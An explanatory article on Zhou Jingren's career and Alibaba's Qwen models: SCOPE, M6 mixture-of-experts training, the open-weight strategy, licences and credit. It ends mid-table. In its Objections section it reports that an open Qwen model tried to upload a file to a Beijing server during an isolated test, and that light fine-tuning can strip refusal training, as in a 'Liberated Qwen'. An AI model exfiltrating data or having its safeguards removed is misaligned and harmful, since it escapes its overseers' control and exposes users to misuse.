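# Zhou Jingren and the development of Alibaba's Qwen models

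## Who is Zhou Jingren, and what did he build before Qwen?

Zhou Jingren (周靖人), who publishes as Jingren Zhou, is a computer scientist and the chief scientist of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. He took that post in June 2026, after leading the laboratory that developed Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models and multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. The Southern Metropolis Daily reporter 林 (2026) writes in *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？* that his task now is to set up a research institute for frontier AI.

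Zhou spent most of his career before Qwen working on systems that spread one computation over many machines. He took his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University, then worked at Microsoft for about eleven years. According to GeekWire, he spent four of them as a database researcher and nearly seven as a manager working on big-data architecture and distributed computing. The main system he worked on there was SCOPE.

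### SCOPE at Microsoft

By the mid-2000s, search engines' logs of what users typed had outgrown any single machine, and traditional parallel databases could be prohibitively expensive at that size. Google handled the problem with MapReduce, in which a programmer writes one function that sorts records into groups and another that summarises each group, and the system runs both on many machines at once. This works well for jobs that fit that pattern, but more complicated jobs have to be split into a chain of such pairs. The programmer has to choose the order of the chain by hand, and a poor choice can make the job slower by orders of magnitude.

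*SCOPE* (Chaiken, Jenkins and colleagues, 2008) described Microsoft's alternative. The user writes a short script that looks like SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a compiler works out how to run it in parallel, so the script doesn't have to mention machines. The paper's running example finds the most popular searches in a log. The script selects each search string and its count (`SELECT query, COUNT(*)`), groups identical strings (`GROUP BY query`), keeps those that occur more than 1,000 times (`HAVING count > 1000`), and sorts them from most to least frequent (`ORDER BY count DESC`).

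The log itself sits in Cosmos, Microsoft's storage and computing platform, which cuts a file into pieces of a few hundred megabytes and scatters copies of them over the cluster. The SCOPE compiler turns the script into a graph in which each node is a small ordinary program and each edge is a flow of data. For complicated queries an optimizer generates equivalent versions of the plan, estimates what each would cost and picks the cheapest. Suppose that users typed "weather" 400 times in the pieces of the log stored on one rack of machines, and 700 times in the pieces on another. The plan then runs in eight stages:

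1. Many machines read their pieces of the log at the same time and keep only the search strings.
2. Each rack adds up its own counts. The first now holds a single row, "weather, 400", instead of 400 rows, and the second holds "weather, 700".
3. The system divides the rows by search string, so that both "weather" rows end up in the same partition.
4. Each partition completes its totals. "Weather" comes to 1,100.
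5. Each partition throws out the strings that miss the threshold. "Weather" stays.
6. Each partition sorts what it has left.
7. One machine merges the sorted lists.
8. The system writes the result to a Cosmos file.

Most of the saving comes from the second stage. Partial counts add up to the same total however they are grouped, so machines within each rack can do much of the adding before sending anything over the network between racks, the part of a large cluster that gets congested first. A median could not be computed this way. While the plan runs, a program called the Job Manager starts each node once its inputs are ready, tries to place it on or near the machine that holds its data, and reruns failed nodes up to a limit.

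Chaiken and colleagues used SCOPE to run all 22 business queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark, on a small cluster of 84 machines. For the two queries they reported in detail, running time fell in proportion to the number of machines and rose in proportion to the data. They published ratios rather than actual times and tested no rival system, so the results are evidence that SCOPE scaled, but not that it was faster than MapReduce. They did compare programming effort, reporting that a word-counting program that took about 70 lines of C++ for MapReduce took five or six lines of SCOPE. Microsoft staff were already using SCOPE daily. Five years later, in *SCOPE*, the abstract of an invited talk, Zhou (2013) described the system as running on tens of thousands of machines at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

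Zhou seems to have been one of several people who built SCOPE and a leading figure in its optimizer. He is the last of seven authors on the 2008 paper, but the list is alphabetical, so the order doesn't show how much he contributed. The acknowledgements credit two other people with an earlier prototype and a third with building the SCOPE team. The patent application by Chaiken, Dedu-Constantin and colleagues (2010) names Zhou among eight inventors. Later papers are better evidence of his own share, because the first author is normally the main contributor. The 2008 paper described the third stage above, deciding how and when to divide the data, as crucial to a good plan, and Zhou is first author of a 2010 paper on building that decision into the optimizer. He is also first author of *Advanced Partitioning Techniques for Massively Distributed Computation* (Zhou, Bruno and Lin, 2012) and of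 *SCOPE* (Zhou, Bruno and colleagues, 2012), a journal account of the whole system whose six authors are not listed alphabetically.

### iDST, DAMO Academy, Taobao and Ant

Sources disagree on when he moved to Alibaba. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of Zhou's April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, gives 2015. A Fudan University speaker biography gives July 2016, and 林 also gives 2016. The GeekWire notice probably explains the gap. It covered his appointment as chief scientist of Alibaba Cloud, but his LinkedIn profile listed him as a vice president of Alibaba Group from June 2015. The Chinese press reported the appointment in July 2016, and 李 (2016), in *前微软合伙人周靖人加入阿里云 任首席科学家*, presented it as his arrival at the company. So he most likely joined in mid-2015, and later biographies used the date of the announcement.

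The post put him in charge of teams in China and the United States, Alibaba Cloud's big-data platform, and the Institute of Data Science and Technologies (iDST), which worked on large-scale machine learning, speech, language, images and video. DoNews' *阿里还需要周靖人吗？* (2026), a commentator's profile, credits him with leading the effort to build iDST. He may have expanded the institute, but he is unlikely to have founded it, since LatePost dates it to 2014, before either of his arrival dates. By June 2017 it was recruiting widely. 李's *NASA计划急速推进* reported that Ren Xiaofeng, a computer-vision scientist from Amazon, had joined as its deputy head, and that Alibaba sold the institute's technology to other industries through its cloud.

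Later in 2017, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, opened DAMO Academy, a larger research organisation that took over iDST's role. He promised more than 100 billion yuan for research over three years. According to DoNews, Zhou was one of the thirteen senior scientists the academy brought together in its first two years.

Zhou also ran parts of the business. His web page lists search, recommendation and the advertising platform among the divisions he managed at Alibaba, along with its data and AI infrastructure. At Taobao, the company's main shopping site, search and recommendation determined which products a shopper saw and in what order. According to DoNews, he then moved to Ant, Alibaba's financial-technology affiliate, to run its "intelligent engine" and central data platform. No source gives firm dates for either job. Zhou told LatePost that he was responsible for Taobao's search and recommendation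 when Alibaba chose to begin with multimodal models, and he dates that multimodal work to 2019.

### Why Alibaba started with multimodal models

Those models depended on pretraining. Until the late 2010s, engineers usually built a machine-learning model for one task, using examples that people had selected and labelled for that task. In the interview, Zhou gave the example of a face-recognition model, which did not carry over to recognising objects. A pretrained model first trains on a very large and mostly unlabelled body of data, using exercises made from the data itself, such as filling in blanked-out words or guessing the next word. Engineers then adapt it to particular tasks with far fewer examples. Zhou said that Alibaba invested early because it saw early how well such models generalise.

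OpenAI took the method furthest with text. Zhou says Alibaba started differently because text alone was not enough for online shopping. He said that understanding a product on Taobao requires combining its pictures, description and reviews with records of what users click and browse. When LatePost asked whether the aim had been e-commerce rather than general intelligence, he answered that e-commerce was one target, and that general AI would need several kinds of input anyway. He said this in 2025, when Qwen was already a success, so the second part of his answer may partly reflect hindsight. In 2021 the team gave a simpler reason, which was that nearly all multimodal pretraining used English data, and there was no large dataset or large model for Chinese.

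The dataset partly matches Zhou's account. *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) describes 292 gigabytes of Chinese text and 1.9 terabytes of images, about 60 million pictures, gathered from encyclopedias, web pages, forums, question-and-answer sites and Alibaba's product listings. The listings supplied 8 million of the pictures and only about 4% of the text. The sources do not include the clicks and browsing records that Zhou also mentioned. The influence of Alibaba's retail business is clearer in the model's design. Most multimodal systems of the time first ran a program to detect the objects in an image. When the team tried this on a million product photographs, more than 90% had fewer than five objects, so they cut each image into a grid of patches and gave the model the patches in order. The model then trained on four tasks: restoring blanked-out text, continuing text, captioning an image,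 and restoring text with an image as a clue.

### Parameters and experts in M6

Alibaba announced the M6 models by their parameter counts, which rose a hundredfold within 2021. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people in the field widely used their total to measure a model's power at the time. That total is a misleading measure for most of the M6 series because those models use a design called mixture of experts (MoE).

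M6 is a transformer, a stack of layers that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every layer has a feed-forward block, a sub-network that works on each token separately. In a dense model there is one block per layer and every token goes through it. An MoE layer has many such blocks, the "experts", and a small router in front of them. For a token x, the router computes a score gᵢ(x) for every expert i and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

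pᵢ(x) = exp(gᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x))

It keeps the k experts with the highest weights, usually one or two, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x). The other experts do not run for that token.

The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to the right chip and back, and too many may go to the same one. Lin and colleagues therefore capped each expert at an equal share of the batch's tokens multiplied by a factor slightly above one. With 8,192 tokens, 1,024 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert processes at most ten tokens, and an eleventh skips the experts and continues to the next layer. The third stage of a SCOPE query has much the same problem, because rows travel to the machine responsible for their search string. The papers don't show whether Zhou's earlier work influenced Alibaba's training software.

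| Model | Date | Design | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6-base | March 2021 | dense | 327 million | 1 | – |
| M6-10B | March 2021 | dense | 10 billion | 1 | – |
| M6-100B | March 2021 | MoE | 100 billion | 1,024 | 128 Nvidia A100 |
| M6-T | May 2021 | MoE | 1 trillion | 960 | 480 Nvidia V100 |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | MoE | 10 trillion | 10,240 | 512 Nvidia V100 |

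M6-base and M6-100B both have 24 layers of the same width. M6-100B has about 300 times as many parameters, but nearly all of them are in its extra experts, so a token that goes to one expert per layer passes through roughly as many parameters in either model. In the dense M6-10B, every token passes through all 10 billion parameters, so M6-100B does far less work per token despite its larger total. Their final training losses (prediction error, lower is better) were close, at 2.253 for M6-10B and 2.297 for M6-100B, which trained in about half the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is rough, because M6-10B had the advantage of earlier training on text. Makers of MoE models now commonly give both the total number of parameters and the number active at a time, as Alibaba did in 2025 for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion in total and 22 billion active.

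M6-10B answered 74.7% of questions about images correctly, compared with 71.0% for M6-base and 66.8% for a transformer without the pretraining, as judged by people on a sample of only 200. M6-base correctly identified whether a product picture matched a search phrase 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an earlier Chinese model of similar size. With further training, M6 could also generate pictures of products from descriptions, including camouflage high heels that no shop sold. These were good results for a Chinese-language model in 2021, though the competition was fairly weak. The team reported task scores for the two dense models, M6-base and M6-10B, but only training loss and speed for M6-100B.

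### One trillion, then ten

The trillion-parameter version was partly a study of routing. In *M6-T*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) questioned the common belief that work must be spread evenly over the experts. They trained one model with a penalty for uneven loads and one without, and the model with the penalty did slightly worse (a loss of 2.694 against 2.645). The number of experts per token mattered more. Using two experts was clearly better than using one, and going to four added less, but picking them one after another slowed training. They therefore split the experts into groups, each with its own router, so that one expert could be picked from every group at the same time. In models of about 10 billion parameters, using two groups worked about as well for captioning product images as picking the top two experts overall, and both did much better than a single expert.

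The team then compared MoE models of 100 billion, 250 billion and 1 trillion parameters that needed similar amounts of computation, and the larger ones learned better. The extra experts therefore helped, although the total parameter count is a poor guide to how an MoE model compares with a dense one. At a trillion parameters, the grouped version reached a given loss about five times as fast as an ordinary MoE model of the same size. The team trained it for only 30,000 steps because computing power was short and the hardware was unstable. Alibaba stressed the efficiency of the training, which used 480 graphics chips, while Google's comparable models had used 2,048 cores of its own specialised processors.

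*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is best read as an engineering demonstration of how to train a ten-trillion-parameter model economically. The team had 512 chips, whose memory could not hold such a model. They first trained a version in which all 48 layers shared one set of parameters, which needed a small fraction of the memory and took 14 seconds per step. Then they copied that set into every layer and trained the copies separately at about 180 seconds per step, keeping part of the model in the computers' ordinary memory. At the moment of copying, the ten trillion parameters were 48 copies of some 200 billion distinct numbers. After about ten days, the model had a lower training loss than M6-T for the same number of examples. Lin and colleagues left open whether it would be any better at real tasks, and described the work as a first step in making very large models cheaper to train.

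### Whose work was M6?

Zhou is 23rd of 25 authors on the first M6 paper, seventh of nine on its shorter conference version, *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021), 14th of 15 on M6-T and 11th of 12 on M6-10T. His name always comes just before those of the corresponding authors. Hongxia Yang of Alibaba is a corresponding author on all four papers, and Jie Tang of Tsinghua University is another on the first paper and its conference version. Junyang Lin, Rui Men and An Yang share first place on the first paper. In computer science, a place near the end usually goes to senior people who direct or support a project, which matches Zhou's description of his role. His place in the author list is not evidence that he designed the router, the grouped experts or the shared layers. The clearest link between M6 and Qwen is the people who worked on both. According to DoNews, Chang Zhou, the fourth author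 of the first paper, and Junyang Lin each went on to head the Qwen model team.

These papers made Alibaba's method public. A trained model is in practice a file holding the values of its parameters, also called its weights. Without that file, a reader would have needed the same data and hundreds of chips to reproduce M6. An open-weight release includes the file, so anyone can run the model on their own machines or train it further. It need not include the training data or the training code, so "open source", Zhou's own term for Qwen, can imply more than such a release contains. In the M6-10T paper, Lin and colleagues were cautious about models trained on non-public data, promising careful evaluation and limits on access. Alibaba moved toward wider access in November 2022, when it opened the model-sharing platform ModelScope with nearly 400 of DAMO Academy's models. Zhou became chief technology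 officer of Alibaba Cloud around the same time.

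## Why did Alibaba release Qwen's weights, and did the reasons hold up?

ModelScope opened in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, and Zhou later said that few people paid attention to it. According to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), the platform grew from 1 million users in April 2023 to 16 million in June 2025, when it held more than 70,000 models.

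The models on ModelScope at its launch came from several years of research at DAMO Academy. Releasing Qwen was harder to justify because Alibaba also wanted to sell it. The company began testing Qwen in April 2023, released the weights of a 7-billion-parameter version that August, and released a version ten times as large in December. In the interview that Pandaily translated, LatePost asked what Alibaba's senior managers had said about the risk of losing paying customers. Zhou answered that there had been no heated discussions.

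### Zhou's argument

Zhou made his case for open weights over several answers. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Models are becoming a basic input to production, as computing power and data already are. Releasing them freely helps them spread, which speeds up the whole industry.
2. Free models lower the cost of trying them. A company can test one in its own business without first having to justify the expense.
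3. Outside developers, including programmers at those companies, then improve on the models, and their work and feedback push the technology forward.
4. Open technology therefore at least catches up with closed technology, and often develops faster. Zhou's examples were Android and Spark, a system for processing big data. On this view, staying closed is the riskier choice.
5. Companies that use models need somewhere to run them, and Alibaba rents out computing power.

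Zhou was least explicit about the last step of his argument. He said that models and the cloud can't be separated, that a model needs a good cloud platform to be cheap to run, and that helping businesses use models fits Alibaba Cloud's purpose, but he didn't say that Alibaba gives models away to sell computing. Without a step like that, the argument explains why open models are good for the industry but not why Alibaba should pay for them.

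LatePost suggested a less flattering explanation, citing a remark by Zhou's former Microsoft colleague Harry Shum that the company in first place stays closed and the one in second place opens up. Zhou replied that open systems such as Spark and Flink had become the mainstream in big data. His reply is a fair argument that open technology can win, but it doesn't show that Alibaba would have released Qwen's weights if it had been ahead.

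The comparison with Spark also has a weak point. A programmer who finds a fault in Spark can fix the source code and submit the change for the next version. Language models don't improve this way. An outside developer can train a copy of Qwen further, but the result is a separate model, and Alibaba has to work out what was useful and build it into the next Qwen.

By January 2026 Zhou had added a public-interest argument. In a discussion on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates, he said that advanced AI needs so much computing power that a few technology giants could end up controlling it. Alibaba is one of those giants, but Zhou said that open models let many more people take part.

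### Qwen3, the worked example

Alibaba released Qwen3 on the day the interview appeared, and the model's design follows Zhou's argument closely. Alibaba previously had separate models for slow and quick answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote out intermediate steps before answering, while Qwen2.5-Instruct answered straight away. A developer who wanted both had to run two models and decide which one should get each question. Qwen3 has both modes in one model, and the user or the developer's software can switch between them. Using the quick mode for simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", avoids the delay and cost of generating unnecessary reasoning.

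Developers can also set a thinking budget, a cap on the tokens the model may use for reasoning. They might allow a few hundred for a customer's question about a refund and 30,000 for a math problem. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that scores rose consistently as the budget grew, so the setting lets developers trade accuracy against time and money.

Getting one model to answer either with or without written reasoning took four stages of post-training. The team first trained it on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on mathematics and code. Next they trained it on a mix of both kinds of answer, and they finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks. Zhou said this was far harder than making a pure reasoning model, because the model has to learn two different patterns of output.

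The largest version, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is an MoE model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token:

22 / 235 ≈ 0.094, or about 9.4%

Each MoE layer has 128 experts and uses eight of them, or 6.25%, for each token. The share of the whole model's parameters used per token is higher because every token also passes through parts that have no experts, such as the attention layers. The design saves computation but not memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the full model takes up about 470 gigabytes, far more than a desktop computer can hold in memory.

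That is one reason for releasing eight sizes. Six are dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a second MoE model has 30 billion in total and 3 billion active. Zhou told LatePost that the 4-billion model suits phones, the 8-billion model suits PCs and cars, and companies most liked the 32-billion model for large commercial uses. He recommended the two MoE models for strong performance at a low running cost, and did not say who the other three sizes were for. The team trained the smaller models largely by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They found that this worked better than reinforcement learning and took less computation.

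Alibaba released all eight models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying. The models worked from the first day with vLLM and SGLang, two popular free programs for running models. Zhou stressed this support, saying a release means little if developers can't easily use it.

### Downloads and derivatives

Many people did build on Qwen's weights. According to LatePost, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in derivative models in October 2024, when it had more than 80,000. Later totals are much higher, including those Alibaba gave in August 2026, which eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) reported.

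| Date | Downloads | Derivative models | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 300 million | more than 100,000 | LatePost; Zhou also gave the derivatives |
| January 2026 | more than 700 million | about 180,000 | CCTV's host; Zhou |
| August 2026 | more than 3 billion | more than 300,000 | Alibaba |

The figures for April 2025 combine Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, with ModelScope and similar sites. Between January and August 2026, downloads more than quadrupled while derivatives rose by about two-thirds. Some of that difference may come from automated systems that download the same files repeatedly, or from a change in how Alibaba counts. Derivatives are probably the better measure, because someone had to modify the model to make one, though a derivative can be a serious product or a hobbyist's experiment. Zhou noted that the count misses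 models whose makers never report them.

There is good evidence that free weights made Qwen cheaper to try and easier to build on. On the CCTV programme, Qian Dongqi, the chairman of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs, said his company chose Qwen because it could adapt the model, run it partly on its own machines and keep costs down. Wang Qian, who runs a robotics company, said his engineers could not have integrated a closed model deeply enough with their own. The programme was built around Qwen's success, so its guests were not a random sample. But DeepSeek also used Qwen to train some of the smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model, and Fei-Fei Li's team used it to train reasoning models very cheaply.

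There is less evidence that outsiders' work improved Qwen itself. Qwen's official page credits "direct community feedback" for shaping Qwen3.6 but doesn't specify which changes came from it. Outside developers have clearly made Qwen more useful, but it is unclear how much they have sped up Alibaba's own research.

### The models Alibaba kept

Alibaba never released the weights of all its Qwen models. When Zhou gave the LatePost interview, the company had been selling a closed model, Qwen2.5-Max, for about three months. Qwen3's largest open model was still a flagship, but from September 2025, when Qwen3-Max came out, the strongest Qwen models were closed.

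| Model | Date | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, eight sizes | April 2025 | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | closed | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | closed | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | open, text-only version | Alibaba's own, with limits |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | closed | – |
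| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | open | Apache 2.0 |

The exception is Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model whose weights Alibaba released. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Competition seems to have played a part in the release. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) describes how other Chinese developers had been overtaking one another in open models while Alibaba kept its best models closed. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after its rival Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the strongest open model. This fits Shum's remark rather well, since Alibaba released its flagship's weights when it was behind.

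Alibaba did not release the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. This was a return to its usual practice, since Qwen3.8-Max had been the only open Max model, although Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba then released a small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) confirms that its weights are free for commercial use, and 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that more small and medium-sized models will follow. As of early December 2026, Alibaba gives away small models and sells access to its best one.

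### Have open models caught up?

In August 2026 the best open models were close behind the best closed ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on it and Kimi K3 scored 60. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, scored 57, but Anthropic already had stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

The gap was wider on some difficult tasks. Qwen's model card gives Qwen3.8-Max 67.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 80.0 for Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were 43.6 and 53.3. Qwen3.8-Max did better than Fable 5 at following detailed instructions and at reproducing the code behind research papers. Alibaba compiled these figures, and some come from tests run under different conditions. The Qwen scores are for the version on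 Alibaba's own servers, not the one people can download.

Closed models have improved since then, including Alibaba's. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE 1.1, where Qwen3.8-Max had scored 56.6 three months earlier. Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, so the new scores can't be compared with those from August. On the new scale, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25, the highest for any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scored 28. 智东西 also reports that the Qwen model runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, so people can now run a fairly capable model on a good home computer.

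Zhou's prediction therefore holds in a limited sense. Open models do catch up with any particular closed model, usually within months, but by then the closed developers have something better. His explanation, which credits the many outside contributors, is more doubtful because the strongest open models come from companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, which pay for the training themselves. If those companies stopped releasing their best weights, outside developers would struggle to continue the work, because few could afford to train a 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

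### Do open weights bring in cloud revenue?

Alibaba has reason to think its reasons for releasing the weights held up, but no public figure separates the effect of open weights from that of everything else it sells. In *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙* (September 2025), 李 cited research by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which found that 60–70% of China's 500 largest companies had adopted generative AI and that 53% of those adopters used Alibaba Cloud. 李 attributed this partly to open weights, because many companies run the open Qwen models themselves on computers they rent from Alibaba. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud said that chief executive Eddie Wu expected annual recurring revenue from its model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter. That total includes closed models and doesn't show how many customers started with a free one.

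Releasing the weights can also bring business to Alibaba's rivals, because anyone who downloads Qwen can run it on a rival's cloud, and the rival can sell access to it without having paid for the training. Qwen3.8-Max is too large for almost anyone to run at home, but that helps Alibaba less than one might expect, because customers who need a cloud provider can choose a different one.

Shortly before Qwen3.8-Max was released, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. Under the published terms, a company that sells access to the model, or sells an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. Companies that use the model only internally don't need one, whatever their revenue. eWeek's interpretation is that Alibaba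 uses the free 27-billion-parameter model to attract developers and the Max licence to collect from those who succeed. That strategy is plausible, but eWeek exaggerates the licence's reach, since it mainly affects companies that compete with Alibaba in cloud services and AI assistants.

The newsletter AI Central argued in April 2026 that Alibaba's financial targets were pushing it towards closed models. The company wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years and has promised to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. The release of Qwen3.8-Max four months later counts against a simple version of that claim, but its licence and the closed Qwen4-Max both fit it. Alibaba seems to have concluded that small open models bring in customers, but that giving away its best model loses too many sales. Zhou's last step is probably right for the small models, but Alibaba's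 conduct suggests it has doubts about the large ones.

### Objections

Some critics object to open weights because nobody can take them back. Alibaba can correct or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it has no control over copies on other people's machines, and the Apache licence is irrevocable. People can also strip out the safeguards. Models mostly learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and a fairly small amount of further training can undo that training. Abacus AI, a company in San Francisco, released a "Liberated Qwen" that answers requests without content restrictions.

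Zhou came closest to a reply when he worried about a few giants controlling AI, but that doesn't address misuse. A better reply is that outsiders can examine an open model closely. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Having the weights makes such tests easier to run and repeat, although Alibaba can't change the copies already in use. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than a learned refusal. Alibaba said it removed data that would improve Qwen4-Max's skill at cyberattacks. Such filtering would be more valuable in its open models, because Alibaba can't monitor how people use them.

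Another complaint is about the term "open source". The Qwen3 report uses both "open-weight" and "open-source" for the same models. It describes 36 trillion tokens of training text in 119 languages and dialects, but Alibaba didn't release the text. Qwen3.8-Max is further from the usual meaning of open source. Its licence has commercial limits, Alibaba published no technical report with the model, and the downloadable version can't take in images or switch off its reasoning. A company that just wants to try a model cheaply or adapt it needs only the weights and a permissive licence, so the complaint does little to weaken that part of Zhou's case. It matters more for his comparison with Spark, because Spark's contributors can see everything they are working on.

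The most serious accusation concerns where Qwen's abilities came from. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accusation is against Alibaba, not Zhou. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and dated the activity to late 2024 onwards. The Qwen Team also used distillation to train its small models from its own large ones, but the accusation is about distilling other companies' models. *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026) notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its use at this scale to extract abilities that American companies restrict.

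According to gHale, the agencies also describe these campaigns as the core of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI. If that is true of Alibaba, Qwen's progress is weaker evidence for Zhou's claim that open technology catches up through the work of its own community, because some of it would depend on closed models staying ahead. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen3.8-Max's training data, so outsiders can't settle the question from what it released.

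## How much of Qwen was his to decide?

From late 2022 until June 2026, Zhou ran the laboratory that made Qwen, and he probably did more than anyone else to set its policy of releasing weights. The younger researchers who led the Qwen team made most of the technical decisions about the models. Chief executive Eddie Wu had authority over the money and the organisation around them, and in 2026 he took direct control of the model unit.

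### The lab, the team and the chief executive

In late 2022 Alibaba merged DAMO Academy's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud and formed Tongyi Lab. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026), Zhou became head of the lab, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and deputy head of DAMO Academy at about the same time. He was therefore responsible for both the models and the cloud technology they ran on.

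The Qwen team had its own leader under Zhou Jingren. The first was Zhou Chang, the M6 author who publishes as Chang Zhou. He left in 2024 for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is Alibaba's main Chinese rival in AI apps. TMTPost's *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* reports that more than a dozen colleagues went with him. Lin Junyang, another M6 author, came next. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), an article about Lin, dates his appointment as head of the Qwen project to late 2022, but also describes Zhou Chang as the technical lead for large models before he left. The two men's jobs probably overlapped until 2024.

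Lin studied English and then linguistics before joining DAMO Academy as an algorithm engineer in 2019. At 32 he reached P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks. Former employees told DoNews that Zhou was willing to promote young people and let them get on with the work. Both Qwen leaders had joined Alibaba straight from university. According to the same profile, Zhou led rewrites of unstable software himself. These accounts are anonymous and describe Zhou's habits as a manager, so they don't show which decisions about Qwen he left to Lin.

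Zhou's control over resources had limits. According to TMTPost, several people inside the Qwen team complained that it had long lacked enough computing power and support for its infrastructure, the machines and software used for training. ByteDance reportedly had about 2,000 people working on its foundation models, and Qwen had far fewer on each line of research. When Lin left in March 2026, Alibaba set up a group to gather resources for the models from across the company. BCCCI's *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* names Wu, Zhou and another executive, Fan Yu, as its coordinators. Alibaba would hardly have needed such a group if Zhou could already draw on the whole company's resources.

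### Who gets the credit?

The most direct evidence that Zhou set the open-weight strategy is in the AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with its article about Lin. According to insiders cited in the summary, Zhou defined the strategy "rather than Lin alone", so Lin may have helped. The summary also gives two different wrong years for Lin's departure, so its other details may be unreliable. But DoNews has a similar account, in which Zhou pushed for open models while others in the industry were choosing closed ones, and Zhou's detailed defence of the policy to LatePost is consistent with both.

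Zhou most likely proposed and ran the policy of releasing open models, with Wu having the final say on whether it continued. After Lin left, Wu promised that Alibaba would keep releasing models, in remarks quoted in Business Chief's *Inside Alibaba’s CEO-Led AI Task Force Initiative*. Alibaba also began keeping its strongest models closed while Zhou was still head of the lab. He either agreed with that or accepted it, so it would be wrong to attribute only the open models to him.

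Credit for the models themselves is harder to divide. The largest claim for Zhou is that he "founded and led the development" of Qwen and of Wan, Alibaba's video-generation models. It comes from the biography accompanying the abstract of his talk *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale* (Zhou, 2026), published in the proceedings of VLDB, a leading database conference. Speakers usually write or approve such biographies, so this is best read as his own account. 林 reported a more modest claim from a person familiar with the matter, who told the Chinese press in June 2026 that Zhou was one of the key figures in building the Tongyi team and making Qwen a leading model.

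Other accounts describe Lin in much the same way. EHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*, which carries a China Daily report, credits him with leading the development of Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, and with guiding the smaller Qwen3.5 models. The two claims are compatible if Zhou built and ran the organisation while Lin directed work on particular models. The abstract of Zhou's talk supports this division, because it concerns systems for keeping training running across many machines and the trade-off between speed, cost and reliability when people use a model. Both topics are close to his work on SCOPE.

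Author lists help less here than they did with SCOPE and M6. The Qwen3 report lists its author as the Qwen Team. Even a full list would show only that each person had contributed enough to meet the team's own rules for authorship. As with M6, a senior name near the end could mean close supervision or just that the person ran the department. Author lists also don't show who obtained the computing power, chose the team leader or approved the release of the weights, which are the decisions most likely to have involved Zhou.

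### Lin's departure

Zhou's standing at Alibaba was still rising in late 2025, when he joined the Alibaba Partnership, the small group of senior people who steer the company. 林 dates this to December and Caixin to October. The partnership had shrunk to 17 members by June 2025, from 26 a year earlier. The DoNews column *周靖人走下主舞台* ("Zhou Jingren steps off the main stage", 2026) cites a LatePost report that Tongyi Lab's success in keeping Qwen ahead was one of the main reasons he was admitted.

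His post then changed twice in the first half of 2026:

| From | Zhou's post | Who led the Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
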